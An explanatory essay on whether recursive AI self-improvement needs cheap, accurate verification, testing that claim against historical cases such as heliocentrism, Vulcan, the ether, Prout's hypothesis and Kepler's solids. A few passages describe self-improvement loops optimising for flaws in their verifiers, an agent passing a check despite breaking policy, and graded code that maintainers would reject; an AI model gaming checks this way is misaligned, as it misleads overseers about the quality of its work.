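# Does the history of science show that AI self-improvement can compound without cheap verification?

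## The claim that self-improvement needs cheap verification, and the objection from human science

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Many researchers think this process can sustain itself only where a computer can check results quickly, cheaply and correctly. An objection from the history of science is that scientists built up knowledge for centuries while waiting decades, sometimes far longer, for decisive tests of their theories, and relied on argument and judgment in the meantime. Science still compounded, in that earlier gains made later ones faster or larger, and perhaps AI research could too.

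People proposed self-improving machines long before any machine could attempt it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the idea to I. J. Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", theoretical programs that rewrite themselves in provably optimal ways. AI companies now do parts of this work routinely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also says that no system yet designs its own successor, and that such a system is not inevitable.

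How much this speeds up AI research is hard to measure from outside. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing company data and interviewing staff. As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where both sides of the dispute would expect a speed-up.

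All research repeats a loop of proposing an idea, checking it in some way, and using the result to guide the next proposal. Each cycle is very quick in a test Anthropic runs with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

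In that test, the verdicts only help the model choose among its own rewrites. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check to change the model itself. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics, accepts some and rejects the rest. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so a developer can repeat the cycle as often as the computing budget allows.

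### The claim at full strength

The best-known argument for the importance of easy verification is Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei, an AI researcher, observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are also harder to check than to propose.

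His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
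- the check can rank solutions by degree, where a bare pass or fail could not.

These conditions help because a neural network learns through a long series of small weight adjustments, and under them it gets many adjustments with a lot of information in each. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by first writing, for instance, an answer key or a thorough set of test cases.

Wei's law is loose. Wei offers no unit of verifiability, and "proportional" is best read as a figure of speech. The law also implies only that tasks that are hard to check are hard to train for, not that training for them is impossible. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which proposes five laws of self-improvement, makes a stronger claim. Under its first law, "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier", self-improvement can enter only the domains where checking is possible, and capability determines only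 whether entering them would be worthwhile.

The broadest evidence for this comes from a survey by Chen and colleagues, which ranks the signals that drive self-improvement by reliability. Proof checkers and type systems come first, followed by tests, compilers and benchmarks, then AI models trained or prompted to act as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answer. The more reliable the signal, the stronger the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated with it. In one experiment in the survey, models from three providers criticised and revised their own output for ten rounds with no outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made that amount rise again.

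Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern qualitative, and it may also partly reflect selection. *MetaRSI / RSI2* attributes its first law to people building loops where they are easy to close, which is where verification takes no effort. If so, published successes would cluster around easy checks even if slower or vaguer signals could also work, because few teams would have tried hard to use those signals. The survey also covers only what the leading companies choose to publish.

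Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues make a version of the claim about AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They question how far AI can improve itself by hill climbing, which means making a change, keeping it if a score goes up, and repeating. They expect hill climbing on checkable tasks to speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not to produce broad self-improvement or explosive progress. In the companion paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers. They list what they think hill climbing can't achieve: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

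Kapoor and Narayanan support the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does half of all research work a hundred times faster, research as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as fast. But the result depends heavily on *p*. Anthropic puts the setting of research directions at a single-digit percentage of the work. If 5% is left to people, the same hundredfold gain makes the whole about 17 times faster, and even faster machines could not raise that above 20 times unless the human share shrank. The two camps therefore disagree partly about how much of AI research resists automatic checking, which nobody has measured well.

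Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position in November, when they founded STABL, a research organisation. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to test forecasts of it, because their model of progress differs from the one behind most such forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones, which have no fixed measure of success. The rapid gains on verifiable tasks are well documented. It is harder to establish that the gap is growing, because this takes repeated measurements of open-ended work, and the group had published only its first round.

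Together, these views amount to a stronger claim than Wei's. AI systems can improve their successors broadly, round after round, only in parts of research where checks are good enough and cheap enough to run thousands of times. Choosing what to work on lacks such checks, so the loop will stall there or move only as fast as the people who choose.

### What "needs" and "cheap" may mean

Researchers who say that self-improvement needs verification may have any of three jobs in mind for it.

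One use of verdicts is in training, the subject of Wei's law and RLVR. Training requires an enormous number of verdicts because each one changes the model only slightly.

Another method is to select among a model's ideas without changing the model. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, does this by generating candidate programs and keeping those that score well. It has found faster routines for matrix multiplication and better schedules for data centres, both of which feed back into AI development. Selection needs one verdict per candidate, and even a rough verdict helps if it rejects more bad ideas than good ones.

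Verification's remaining job is to make earlier work safe to build on. If an AI system adopts a training method that only seems better, its successor starts from that mistake, and so may every later system. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, explains that a self-improvement loop can measure success only through its verifier, so it optimises for any flaw the verifier has. Building safely on earlier work may take few checks, but they have to be correct and come before too much later work depends on the result.

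The claim could be true for one of these jobs and false for another. A model might learn good judgment by imitating human researchers, with no automatic check anywhere in its training, and still need checks to sort its proposals. Human scientists such as Newton did not learn from thousands of automatically scored attempts, so the history of science provides little evidence about what it takes to train a neural network. It provides much more direct evidence about how a research community selects ideas and builds on those it has not yet confirmed.

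"Cheap" also combines several requirements: speed, low cost, automation and accuracy. Wei's diet is slow to verify. Chen and colleagues report that marking every step of a model's reasoning gives a better training signal than marking only the final answer, but this is expensive and not automated when people do the marking.

Accuracy is the easiest of these virtues to overlook, because a check can have all the others and still be wrong. *Veritas* gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. A program can confirm that a refund went through, but company policy also requires the agent to ask for confirmation beforehand and to report afterwards. A check that ignores those duties is instant, free and automatic, but it can pass an agent that broke the policy. Accuracy is also central to Reed's argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He cites a finding that project maintainers would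 reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark. He also argues that AI researchers sealed inside a data centre would get better at their tests without being able to tell whether they were getting better at anything else. His conclusion is about superintelligence in every domain, which is a more ambitious target than better AI research.

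A historical case can count against one part of the claim without counting against the others. A theory that waited a century for a decisive experiment counts against the need for speed but not the need for accuracy, since the experiment did eventually settle the matter. If scientists rightly accepted the theory well before the experiment, the case also counts against the need for automation.

### The objection in premises

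Set out step by step, the objection runs as follows.

1. Human science compounded: its results made further results easier to reach.
2. Its checking was slow, disputed and dependent on judgment.
3. AI research is like science in the relevant respects.
4. So AI research can compound without cheap verification.

Premises 1 and 2 together form a counterexample. If even one research enterprise compounded without cheap verification, then compounding in general does not require it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the physicist Michael Nielsen discuss the evidence in the April 2026 interview *Michael Nielsen – How science actually progresses*. Patel says physicists adopted what now looks like the right interpretation of relativity before experiments had shown it to be preferable. Nielsen agrees that the community changed its view, but he resists calling that change a process. Several of the greatest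 physicists of the time never accepted the new interpretation, and there was "no centralized authority or centralized method" to persuade them. *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* similarly says that outside rewards reach working scientists late and are very noisy, so researchers depend on inner conviction and on checking themselves.

The conclusion is only that AI research can compound without cheap verification, which leaves open how fast. Someone could accept all four steps and still agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that hill climbing won't bring explosive progress, since progress that compounds over centuries isn't explosive.

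The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where the phrase "the relevant respects" leaves a good deal unspecified. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on using AI to make AI safe, distinguishes tasks where the aim is to make a number go up, normal empirical science, and conceptual research. It argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, though this is harder than reading off a number. It raises more concern about conceptual research, where people evaluate ideas mainly by thinking about them. AI research includes all three, and the proportions matter. Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the daily work of an AI laboratory as mostly a grind for small efficiency gains, and only occasionally a search for new paradigms. Ball finds current models weak at research agendas, but wonders how much that matters if a gifted human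 can have many automated junior researchers test each idea.

If Ball is right, the comparison with Copernicus or Einstein is a poor one. But a computer can check small efficiency gains, so a laboratory that relies on them could keep improving its systems for some time, even if the argument from the history of science fails. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* raises the similar possibility that research on AI capabilities may have the short feedback loops that training requires, although many other fields have long ones. Premise 3 matters most for whatever part of AI progress depends on new ideas that no existing benchmark rewards.

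### The same history, the opposite conclusion

Patel himself draws nearly the opposite lesson from these facts. His essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* replies to people who expect AI to excel at scientific breakthroughs because science is verifiable and AI does best where verification is quick. Patel argues that verifying a theory can take decades or centuries (it was 1838 before astronomers measured the stellar shift that heliocentrism implies), that a better theory may at first predict less accurately than its rival, and that experiments often fail to rule out rival theories. He concludes that developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to train models to make big conceptual breakthroughs. He also thinks a society of AI scientists would need individual members stubborn enough to pursue unfashionable research programmes for decades.

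Patel grants that scientists made progress ahead of their tests, through some mixture of judgment and heuristics that he says nobody understands well enough to describe, let alone turn into a training signal. Scientists could not have sorted good theories from bad using late and ambiguous experiments alone, so they must have relied on judgment for much of it. A defender of the objection concludes from this that a research community with good judgment can do without cheap verification. Patel concludes that a training method built on cheap verification will not produce that judgment. Both can be right, because the objection is about how a community selects ideas and builds on them, and Patel's inference is about how to train one of its members. They conflict only if RLVR is the sole way for a model to acquire research judgment, and the historical record cannot settle whether it is.

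One reply to premise 1, that science compounded, is that it did so over centuries, and checking an idea often took years, while recursive self-improvement is forecast to take years or months. Speed also bears on premise 3, because AI researchers can test many of their ideas far sooner than astronomers could, and to that extent the two enterprises differ. One reply to premise 2 is that experiment did verify scientific ideas, though after a delay. On that reading, the history shows compounding with delayed verification, and it does not suggest that an AI research programme could compound if its ideas were never verified.

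The other reply to premise 3 concerns judgment, which human scientists had and AI systems would have to acquire, most plausibly from the records that human researchers have left. Patel suggests in the interview that if the tastes that guided good scientists point in a consistent direction, developers might build that bias into AI systems and manage without a verification loop. Nielsen is doubtful. He says scientists already study what worked before and apply it, so fields get stuck, almost by definition, where the old heuristics fail. Anthropic is more hopeful, and suggests that models may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as they did with the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

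## How long scientific ideas waited for a decisive test

The objection's second premise is that science checked its ideas slowly. Introducing his interview with Nielsen, Patel recalls that when Aristarchus proposed that the Earth circles the Sun, ancient critics answered that the stars should then appear to shift over the year. Astronomers first measured such a shift in 1838. "That's a 2,000-year verification loop," Patel writes. His other main cases are the ether, the planets Neptune and Vulcan, and the atomic weight of chlorine. All four were slow in some respect, but historians tell parts of these stories differently, in ways that affect how much scientists had to rely on judgment.

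### Heliocentrism before 1838

Astronomers call the shift stellar parallax. A raised finger appears to jump in the same way when you look at it with one eye and then the other. The Earth's orbit supplies two viewpoints six months apart, and the farther away the star, the smaller the shift. Aristarchus of Samos made his proposal in the third century BC (Patel sometimes says the second). Patel says the Athenians rejected it, but there is little evidence that they did, or of how much the parallax argument mattered. Most of what we know comes from a short report by Archimedes, who says Aristarchus put the stars enormously far away. That answers the objection correctly, but nobody at the time could have checked whether it was true or just an excuse.

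In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus revived the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. In the usual story, medieval astronomers had kept Ptolemy's Earth-centred system accurate by adding more and more epicycles, small circles whose centres ride on larger ones. Patel repeats this story in the essay and adds that Copernicus's system was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler. In the interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician tells Patel that Copernicus's system was a lot simpler but much less accurate.

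The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich tested these claims by computer in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975). He calculated where the planets were in the sixteenth century and compared this with the almanacs of the time. Before Copernicus, almanacs sometimes misplaced Mars by 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Tables based on Copernicus were still wrong by nearly 5 degrees in 1625. Gingerich also recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard tables since the thirteenth century, and used them to generate three centuries of daily positions. These matched the leading almanac of the early 1500s so closely that he concluded its maker had used Ptolemy's plain scheme, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. Copernicus needed 18 circles to give the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, three more than Ptolemy.

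Patel is right that the new system wasn't simpler by that count, but the accumulated epicycles are a myth, and the new system was about as inaccurate as the old one, not less accurate as Patel says. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the century, first compared his own observations with both sets of predictions in 1564, according to Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*. His notebooks include occasional cases where the older tables did better. Historians also disagree about whether astronomers felt that their subject was in crisis. Thomas Kuhn thought they did, Gingerich found no sign of it, and *Was There a Crisis before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988) reopened the question.

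In 1543 Copernicus could offer a coherent system. It fixed the relative sizes of the planets' orbits, whereas in Ptolemy's system an astronomer could change the size of one orbit without changing the others. The planets' occasional backward drift across the sky also followed directly from the Earth overtaking them or being overtaken. Gingerich thinks the fixed proportions motivated Copernicus, and calls the motive aesthetic. But the same taste also misled Copernicus. Gingerich points out in *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* (2000) that he was equally attached to the mistaken idea that heavenly motion must be uniform and circular. His contemporaries found that idea more attractive than the fixed proportions.

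Most sixteenth-century astronomers reasonably decided to wait before choosing between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Brahe tried to settle the question by measuring the distance to Mars, which at its closest should be nearer than the Sun if Copernicus was right and farther if Ptolemy was. He built an underground observatory to keep his instruments steadier. The attempt was hopeless because the solar system is about twenty times larger than anyone then supposed, which put Mars too far away for him to measure its distance.

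The telescope provided the first strong observational test. In 1610 Galileo began observing Venus and found that it goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never appear nearly full, as UNLV's *Venus Phases in Ptolemaic and Copernican systems* shows. Patel says Copernicus's theory predicted the phases. They do follow from its geometry if Venus shines by reflected light, but that doesn't show that Copernicus himself announced them. Rosen (1965) examines the nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy's story that he did.

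Venus's phases didn't show that the Earth moves, because Brahe's earlier compromise implied the same phases. In his system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Evidence against Brahe's system came in stages.

| Date | Evidence | Years after 1543 | What it counted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1610 | Phases of Venus | 67 | Ptolemy's arrangement, but not Brahe's |
| 1627 | Kepler's tables, based on elliptical orbits | 84 | Circular orbits, including Copernicus's |
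| 1687 | Newton's theory of gravitation | 144 | A heavy Sun circling a light Earth |
| Late 1720s | Bradley's aberration of starlight | about 185 | Any motionless Earth |
| 1838 | Bessel's measurement of parallax | 295 | Any motionless Earth |

Johannes Kepler worked out from Brahe's observations that the planets move in ellipses, and used his own tables to predict that Mercury and Venus would cross the Sun's face in 1631. Isaac Newton then derived the planets' orbits, the fall of objects on Earth and the tides from a single theory. In Patel's interview, Nielsen offers this unification as a partial answer to how people could know Copernicus was right before anyone had measured stellar parallax.

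James Bradley was looking for parallax when he discovered the aberration of starlight, a shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion. A person walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, and an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope forward by an angle of roughly *v*/*c*, the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. That is about one ten-thousandth of a radian, or 20 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Because the Earth's direction of motion changes through the year, every star traces a small loop annually, whatever its distance. The parallax that Friedrich Bessel measured in 1838 was about sixty times smaller, and by then hardly any astronomer still needed persuading that the Earth moves.

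The 2,000-year figure is accurate as the time between a prediction and its observation, but it overstates how long researchers waited for a test. For most of that period hardly anyone was proposing heliocentrism, and Gingerich sees no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended it centuries before Copernicus. The first telling observation came 67 years after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and direct evidence of the Earth's motion came after about 185 years. Those are still extremely long waits. But the telescope, better tables and a successful physics helped persuade the scientific community, and only the small group who followed Copernicus before 1610 had to rely on judgment alone.

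### Neptune, Vulcan and the limits of a failed prediction

A failed prediction generally doesn't show which of its assumptions is false. The prediction of visible parallax rested on at least two: that the Earth moves around the Sun, and that the stars are close enough for the shift to be seen. When astronomers saw no shift, they could infer that at least one assumption was false, but they couldn't tell which from the observation alone.

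The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis *H* in physics always yields a prediction *O* only together with other assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, such as assumptions about the instruments or about what else is nearby. If *O* fails, logic requires only that *H* or at least one of the other assumptions is false. As Duhem put it, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges, so that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others.

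That is a claim about logic, and Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that people who draw radical conclusions from it confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Someone can always save a theory, but doing so may be foolish. Cases are harder to judge when saving the theory looks sensible, as it did in two nineteenth-century cases that began in the same way.

Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and proposed that an unseen eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where Le Verrier had said. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either. The orbit is an ellipse that rotates by 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the known planets can explain. Astronomers again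 proposed an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and called it Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Albert Einstein accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravitation.

Nothing astronomers knew at the outset showed that Mercury was the case where Newton's theory was wrong. Patel imagines a determined Newtonian building a bigger telescope, then suspecting a cloud of dust, then suspecting the instruments. Success at any step would have been a triumph. So the same method could quickly confirm a planet that existed but couldn't clearly rule one out, because any failed search might have been a poor one.

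In his 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos counts eighty-five years between scientists accepting Mercury's orbit as an anomaly and accepting it as a refutation of Newton. The count is fifty-six years if it starts with Le Verrier's announcement of the discrepancy in 1859. In either case, astronomers had the necessary measurement for decades before they had a theory that made it decisive.

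### The ether

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Albert Michelson was trying to decide between two theories of the ether when he and Edward Morley ran their experiment in 1887. In Augustin Fresnel's theory, the Earth moved through a stationary ether, so an "ether wind" should blow past us. In George Stokes's theory, the Earth dragged the ether along with it, so there would be no wind at ground level. The popular story is instead that the experiment showed there was no ether, and that Einstein responded in 1905 with special relativity.

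Michelson split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back at right angles, and looked for a difference in their travel times. Over an arm of length *L*, with an ether wind of speed *v*, the round trip along the wind should take (2*L*/*c*)/(1 − *v*²/*c*²) and the round trip across it (2*L*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At the Earth's orbital speed, the two times differ by about one part in 200 million. He found no difference in 1881 and declared the stationary ether refuted. Hendrik Lorentz then pointed out that Michelson had expected an effect twice as large as Fresnel's theory implied. A more careful experiment in 1887 again found no difference.

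Lorentz still kept the ether. He proposed that motion through it shortens objects by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which makes the two travel times exactly equal. He admitted that he couldn't test this, because nobody understood the forces that hold matter together. In 1897 Michelson searched for the ether wind again, at a greater height, where Stokes's theory predicted one, and found none. According to Lakatos, he then concluded that Stokes was wrong and Fresnel right, reversing his earlier conclusion. A 1902 physics textbook described the ether's existence as almost certain. When Michelson won the Nobel Prize in 1907, neither the presentation speeches nor his own lecture mentioned the experiment.

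According to Lakatos, the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 became famous as a great negative result about twenty-five years later, when Einstein's theory was already succeeding. Einstein had started from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion. He derived Lorentz's equations from these without needing the ether, a medium that nobody could detect. Historians still argue about how much Einstein knew of Michelson's work. Nielsen thinks he probably knew of it but that it wasn't decisive for him.

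Patel first says that no experiment could have decided between Lorentz and Einstein. Nielsen answers with measurements from about 1940 of muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere. A muon at rest lasts about 2.2 microseconds on average. If muons moving at nearly the speed of light decayed at the same rate, they would travel about 660 metres on average. Relativity predicts that at 99.5% of the speed of light they decay ten times more slowly, so the average distance becomes 6.6 kilometres and many reach the ground. The measured decay rates agreed with relativity. Lorentz had treated the slowed time in his equations as a mathematical convenience, but the measurements showed that it happened to real particles.

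Nielsen concedes that Lorentz would probably have patched his theory again. Lakatos's essay supports a stronger version of Patel's claim: physicists can strengthen the ether theory until it is observationally equivalent to Einstein's special theory. No muon measurement could then distinguish the two. Muon measurements did rule out weaker versions, but by then physicists had preferred Einstein's account for decades, because it needed no undetectable ether and led to new physics, including the prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Of the four cases, this one best supports the objection, because physicists made a very productive choice before the experiment that supposedly settled it, and that experiment could not fully settle it.

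### Whole-number atomic weights

In 1815 the physician William Prout suggested that every atom is built from hydrogen, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many elements came close, but chlorine was about 35.5 times as heavy, and better measurements, which gave 35.46, weakened his case further. Supporters suspected impure samples, but no chemical purification removed the fraction.

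Chemists disagreed about how to interpret this for most of the century. Jean Stas concluded in 1860, after very careful measurements, that the idea had no foundation. Jean de Marignac accepted the measurements but thought some flaw in the methods might explain the discrepancy. In 1886 William Crookes correctly guessed that some atomic weights might be averages, but the theory he built around the guess failed.

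Research on radioactivity provided the answer after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford's school, and Frederick Soddy in particular, recognised that one element can have atoms of different weights. These isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemical purification could never have separated them, although physical methods can. Natural chlorine is roughly three-quarters chlorine-35 and one-quarter chlorine-37, which gives an average atomic weight of about 35.5. Prout was only partly right, since atoms also contain neutrons and the exact weights of atoms differ slightly from whole numbers.

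The story of loyal Prout supporters overturning one laboratory technique after another comes from Lakatos, who admits in a footnote that it is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history." Patel's version follows this reconstruction. Prout himself denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine a weight of 36.

Even in the tidied version, chemists as a group did not recognise the better theory before the test. Some of the most careful rejected Prout's idea on good evidence, and others held on to it out of what looked like stubbornness. Lakatos says there was never a rational reason to abandon it, but that is easier to say after the discovery of isotopes than it was in 1860, when the fractional atomic weights were well established and the field that would explain them didn't yet exist.

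### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos wanted to explain how scientists can reasonably keep a theory that has failed a test without making it reasonable to keep any theory forever. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme's supporters refuse to give up its "hard core" of claims, such as Newton's laws, but are willing to change the "protective belt" of assumptions around it, such as the number of planets.

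When a prediction fails, supporters adjust the belt. The programme is progressive if each adjustment also predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only fit what people already know, or if the new predictions keep failing. Adding Neptune was progressive because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. Adding Vulcan also made a new prediction, but astronomers never confirmed it.

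Lakatos's original standard gave general relativity no credit for a new fact when it explained Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had already known about the orbit for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment, which counts a known fact as novel if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Lakatos and Zahar used the amended rule to argue that astronomers had good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy.

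It is hard to know when to apply the rule, because a degenerating programme may recover. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules lagged behind its rival for decades before Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it in 1905 to explain Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Paul Feyerabend, writing in the same volume as Lakatos, argued that the standard has practical force only with a time limit, because otherwise nobody knows when to give up. But he also questioned setting a limit, asking, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

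Lakatos answered that his rule was for appraising programmes and didn't tell scientists which to work on. They could continue with a degenerating programme if they admitted its poor record. Feyerabend thought that a rule that never forbids anything is hardly a rule. The Encyclopedia describes the problem as still open and gives an example that is awkward for Lakatos. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with him, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations, far too fast for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

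Feyerabend seems right that Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes could not guide scientists at the time. It describes well what went wrong with Vulcan, but an astronomer in 1870 could not have used it to learn that the search would fail. Something else must have led some scientists to back the right programme early.

### Are the famous cases typical?

Neither Patel nor the people he learned his cases from picked them at random. In the interview with Nielsen, Patel names Lakatos as one of his sources on the ether, and Lakatos's 1970 essay discusses the ether, Mercury and Prout. Lakatos was looking for slow cases because he was arguing against philosophers who thought that experiments settle questions quickly. He introduced the ether case as an example of an experiment whose importance people saw only in retrospect. Such cases are enough to refute the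 view he opposed, but they can't show how long ideas typically waited for a decisive test.

Gingerich considers the Copernican revolution unusual because it took so long. There were few astronomers and they invented instruments slowly, and he thinks the same sequence can now happen in a decade or less. Lakatos gives the faster example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, published in 1913 although it contradicted accepted physics. The model developed very quickly, but it ran into trouble with molecular spectra and other results, and by the mid-1920s wave mechanics was replacing it. Lakatos also says that experiments deciding between successive versions of a single research programme are common and the decision is relatively routine.

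Much of the apparent slowness therefore comes from histories that cover only the large questions and leave out the quicker tests of smaller ones. The famous delays concern theories' core assumptions, such as whether the Earth moves, whether there is an ether, or whether Newton's law of gravitation is exact. While those questions stayed open, astronomers could compare a predicted position with the sky on any clear night, and chemists could weigh another sample. These quick checks couldn't settle the large questions by themselves, but they produced much of the evidence that eventually did.

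There is also a bias in the other direction, because people retell stories about ideas that looked weak and turned out right, and forget most of the ones that looked strong and turned out wrong. In his interview with Patel, Tao describes a rule, promoted by the astronomer Johann Bode, that the planets' distances from the Sun follow a simple numerical pattern. Uranus fitted the pattern, and so did Ceres, which was found in a gap where the rule predicted a planet. By Lakatos's standard, these two successful new predictions were progress. Then Neptune, whose discovery vindicated Newton's theory, turned out to be nowhere near the place Bode's rule assigned it, and astronomers concluded that the pattern was a coincidence.

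How these cases were selected doesn't matter if the objection needs only one counterexample, because scientists accepted relativity before its decisive test. The premise that scientific checking was generally slow needs much more evidence. To estimate the usual delay, or how often early judgments turned out right, a historian would have to sample theories regardless of how they fared, including the many now forgotten. Neither Lakatos nor Patel attempts this.

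## Experiment as a verifier that answers late

Someone who thinks self-improvement needs verification can accept all these delays and still deny that they support the objection. Astronomers eventually found out whether the Earth moves, and chemists found out why chlorine's atomic weight is 35.5, though the answers took a long time and a lot of resources. A test of this kind is a late verifier, meaning that it can settle a question, but only long after people have had to decide whether to build on an idea. If scientists always had late verifiers, the history shows only that they managed without cheap verification, not without verification altogether.

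The distinction matters more as ideas become easier to produce. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI can already propose hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer reviewers can test them, and that small unchecked errors can grow into years of wasted work. In an interview with Patel, Tao makes a similar point about Johannes Kepler, who went through a great many ideas. Tao says such a flow has to be "matched by an equal amount of verification, otherwise it's slop." Kepler is a good case to examine because many of his ideas were wrong and he described his failures in print.

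### Kepler's solids and Brahe's data

In July 1595 Kepler was a 23-year-old mathematics teacher in Graz. While drawing a diagram for his class, he had an idea that soon led him to an explanation of why there are exactly six planets, the number then known. There are only five regular solids, including the cube and the tetrahedron, and six planets have five gaps between them. Kepler nested the solids between the planets' spheres, so that each solid's corners touch the sphere outside it and its faces touch the sphere inside. Each solid fixes the ratio between two neighbouring orbits, with nothing to adjust. For a cube the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and for a tetrahedron it is 1/3.

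Kepler compared these ratios with Copernicus's figures within a few days. *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, gives the results, which allow for each planet's varying distance from the Sun.

| Neighbouring planets | Solid between them | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and Saturn | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Mars and Jupiter | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
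| Earth and Mars | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Venus and Earth | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Mercury and Venus | Octahedron | 0.577, changed to 0.707 | 0.723 |

Two of the five matches are nearly perfect. Mercury fits only because Kepler used a different sphere for the octahedron. The cube is off by 9%, which he excused by citing Jupiter's great distance. The check was quick and easy, but it wasn't accurate enough to settle anything because Copernicus's distances were doubtful. A 5% misfit could come from an error in those distances or in Kepler's theory. Kepler needed better measurements, and only Tycho Brahe had them.

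Brahe had spent twenty years observing from the Danish island of Hven. Høg (2009), in *Tycho Brahe's time*, estimates that this cost one to two per cent of the Danish crown's income, and thinks no state has invested so heavily in science before or since. Tao says the observations were ten times more precise than any earlier ones. Kepler joined Brahe near Prague in 1600, but Brahe shared his figures only piecemeal, often over meals. Brahe died in October 1601. Kepler inherited his post but had to bargain with Brahe's heirs, who delayed publication of Kepler's results until 1609.

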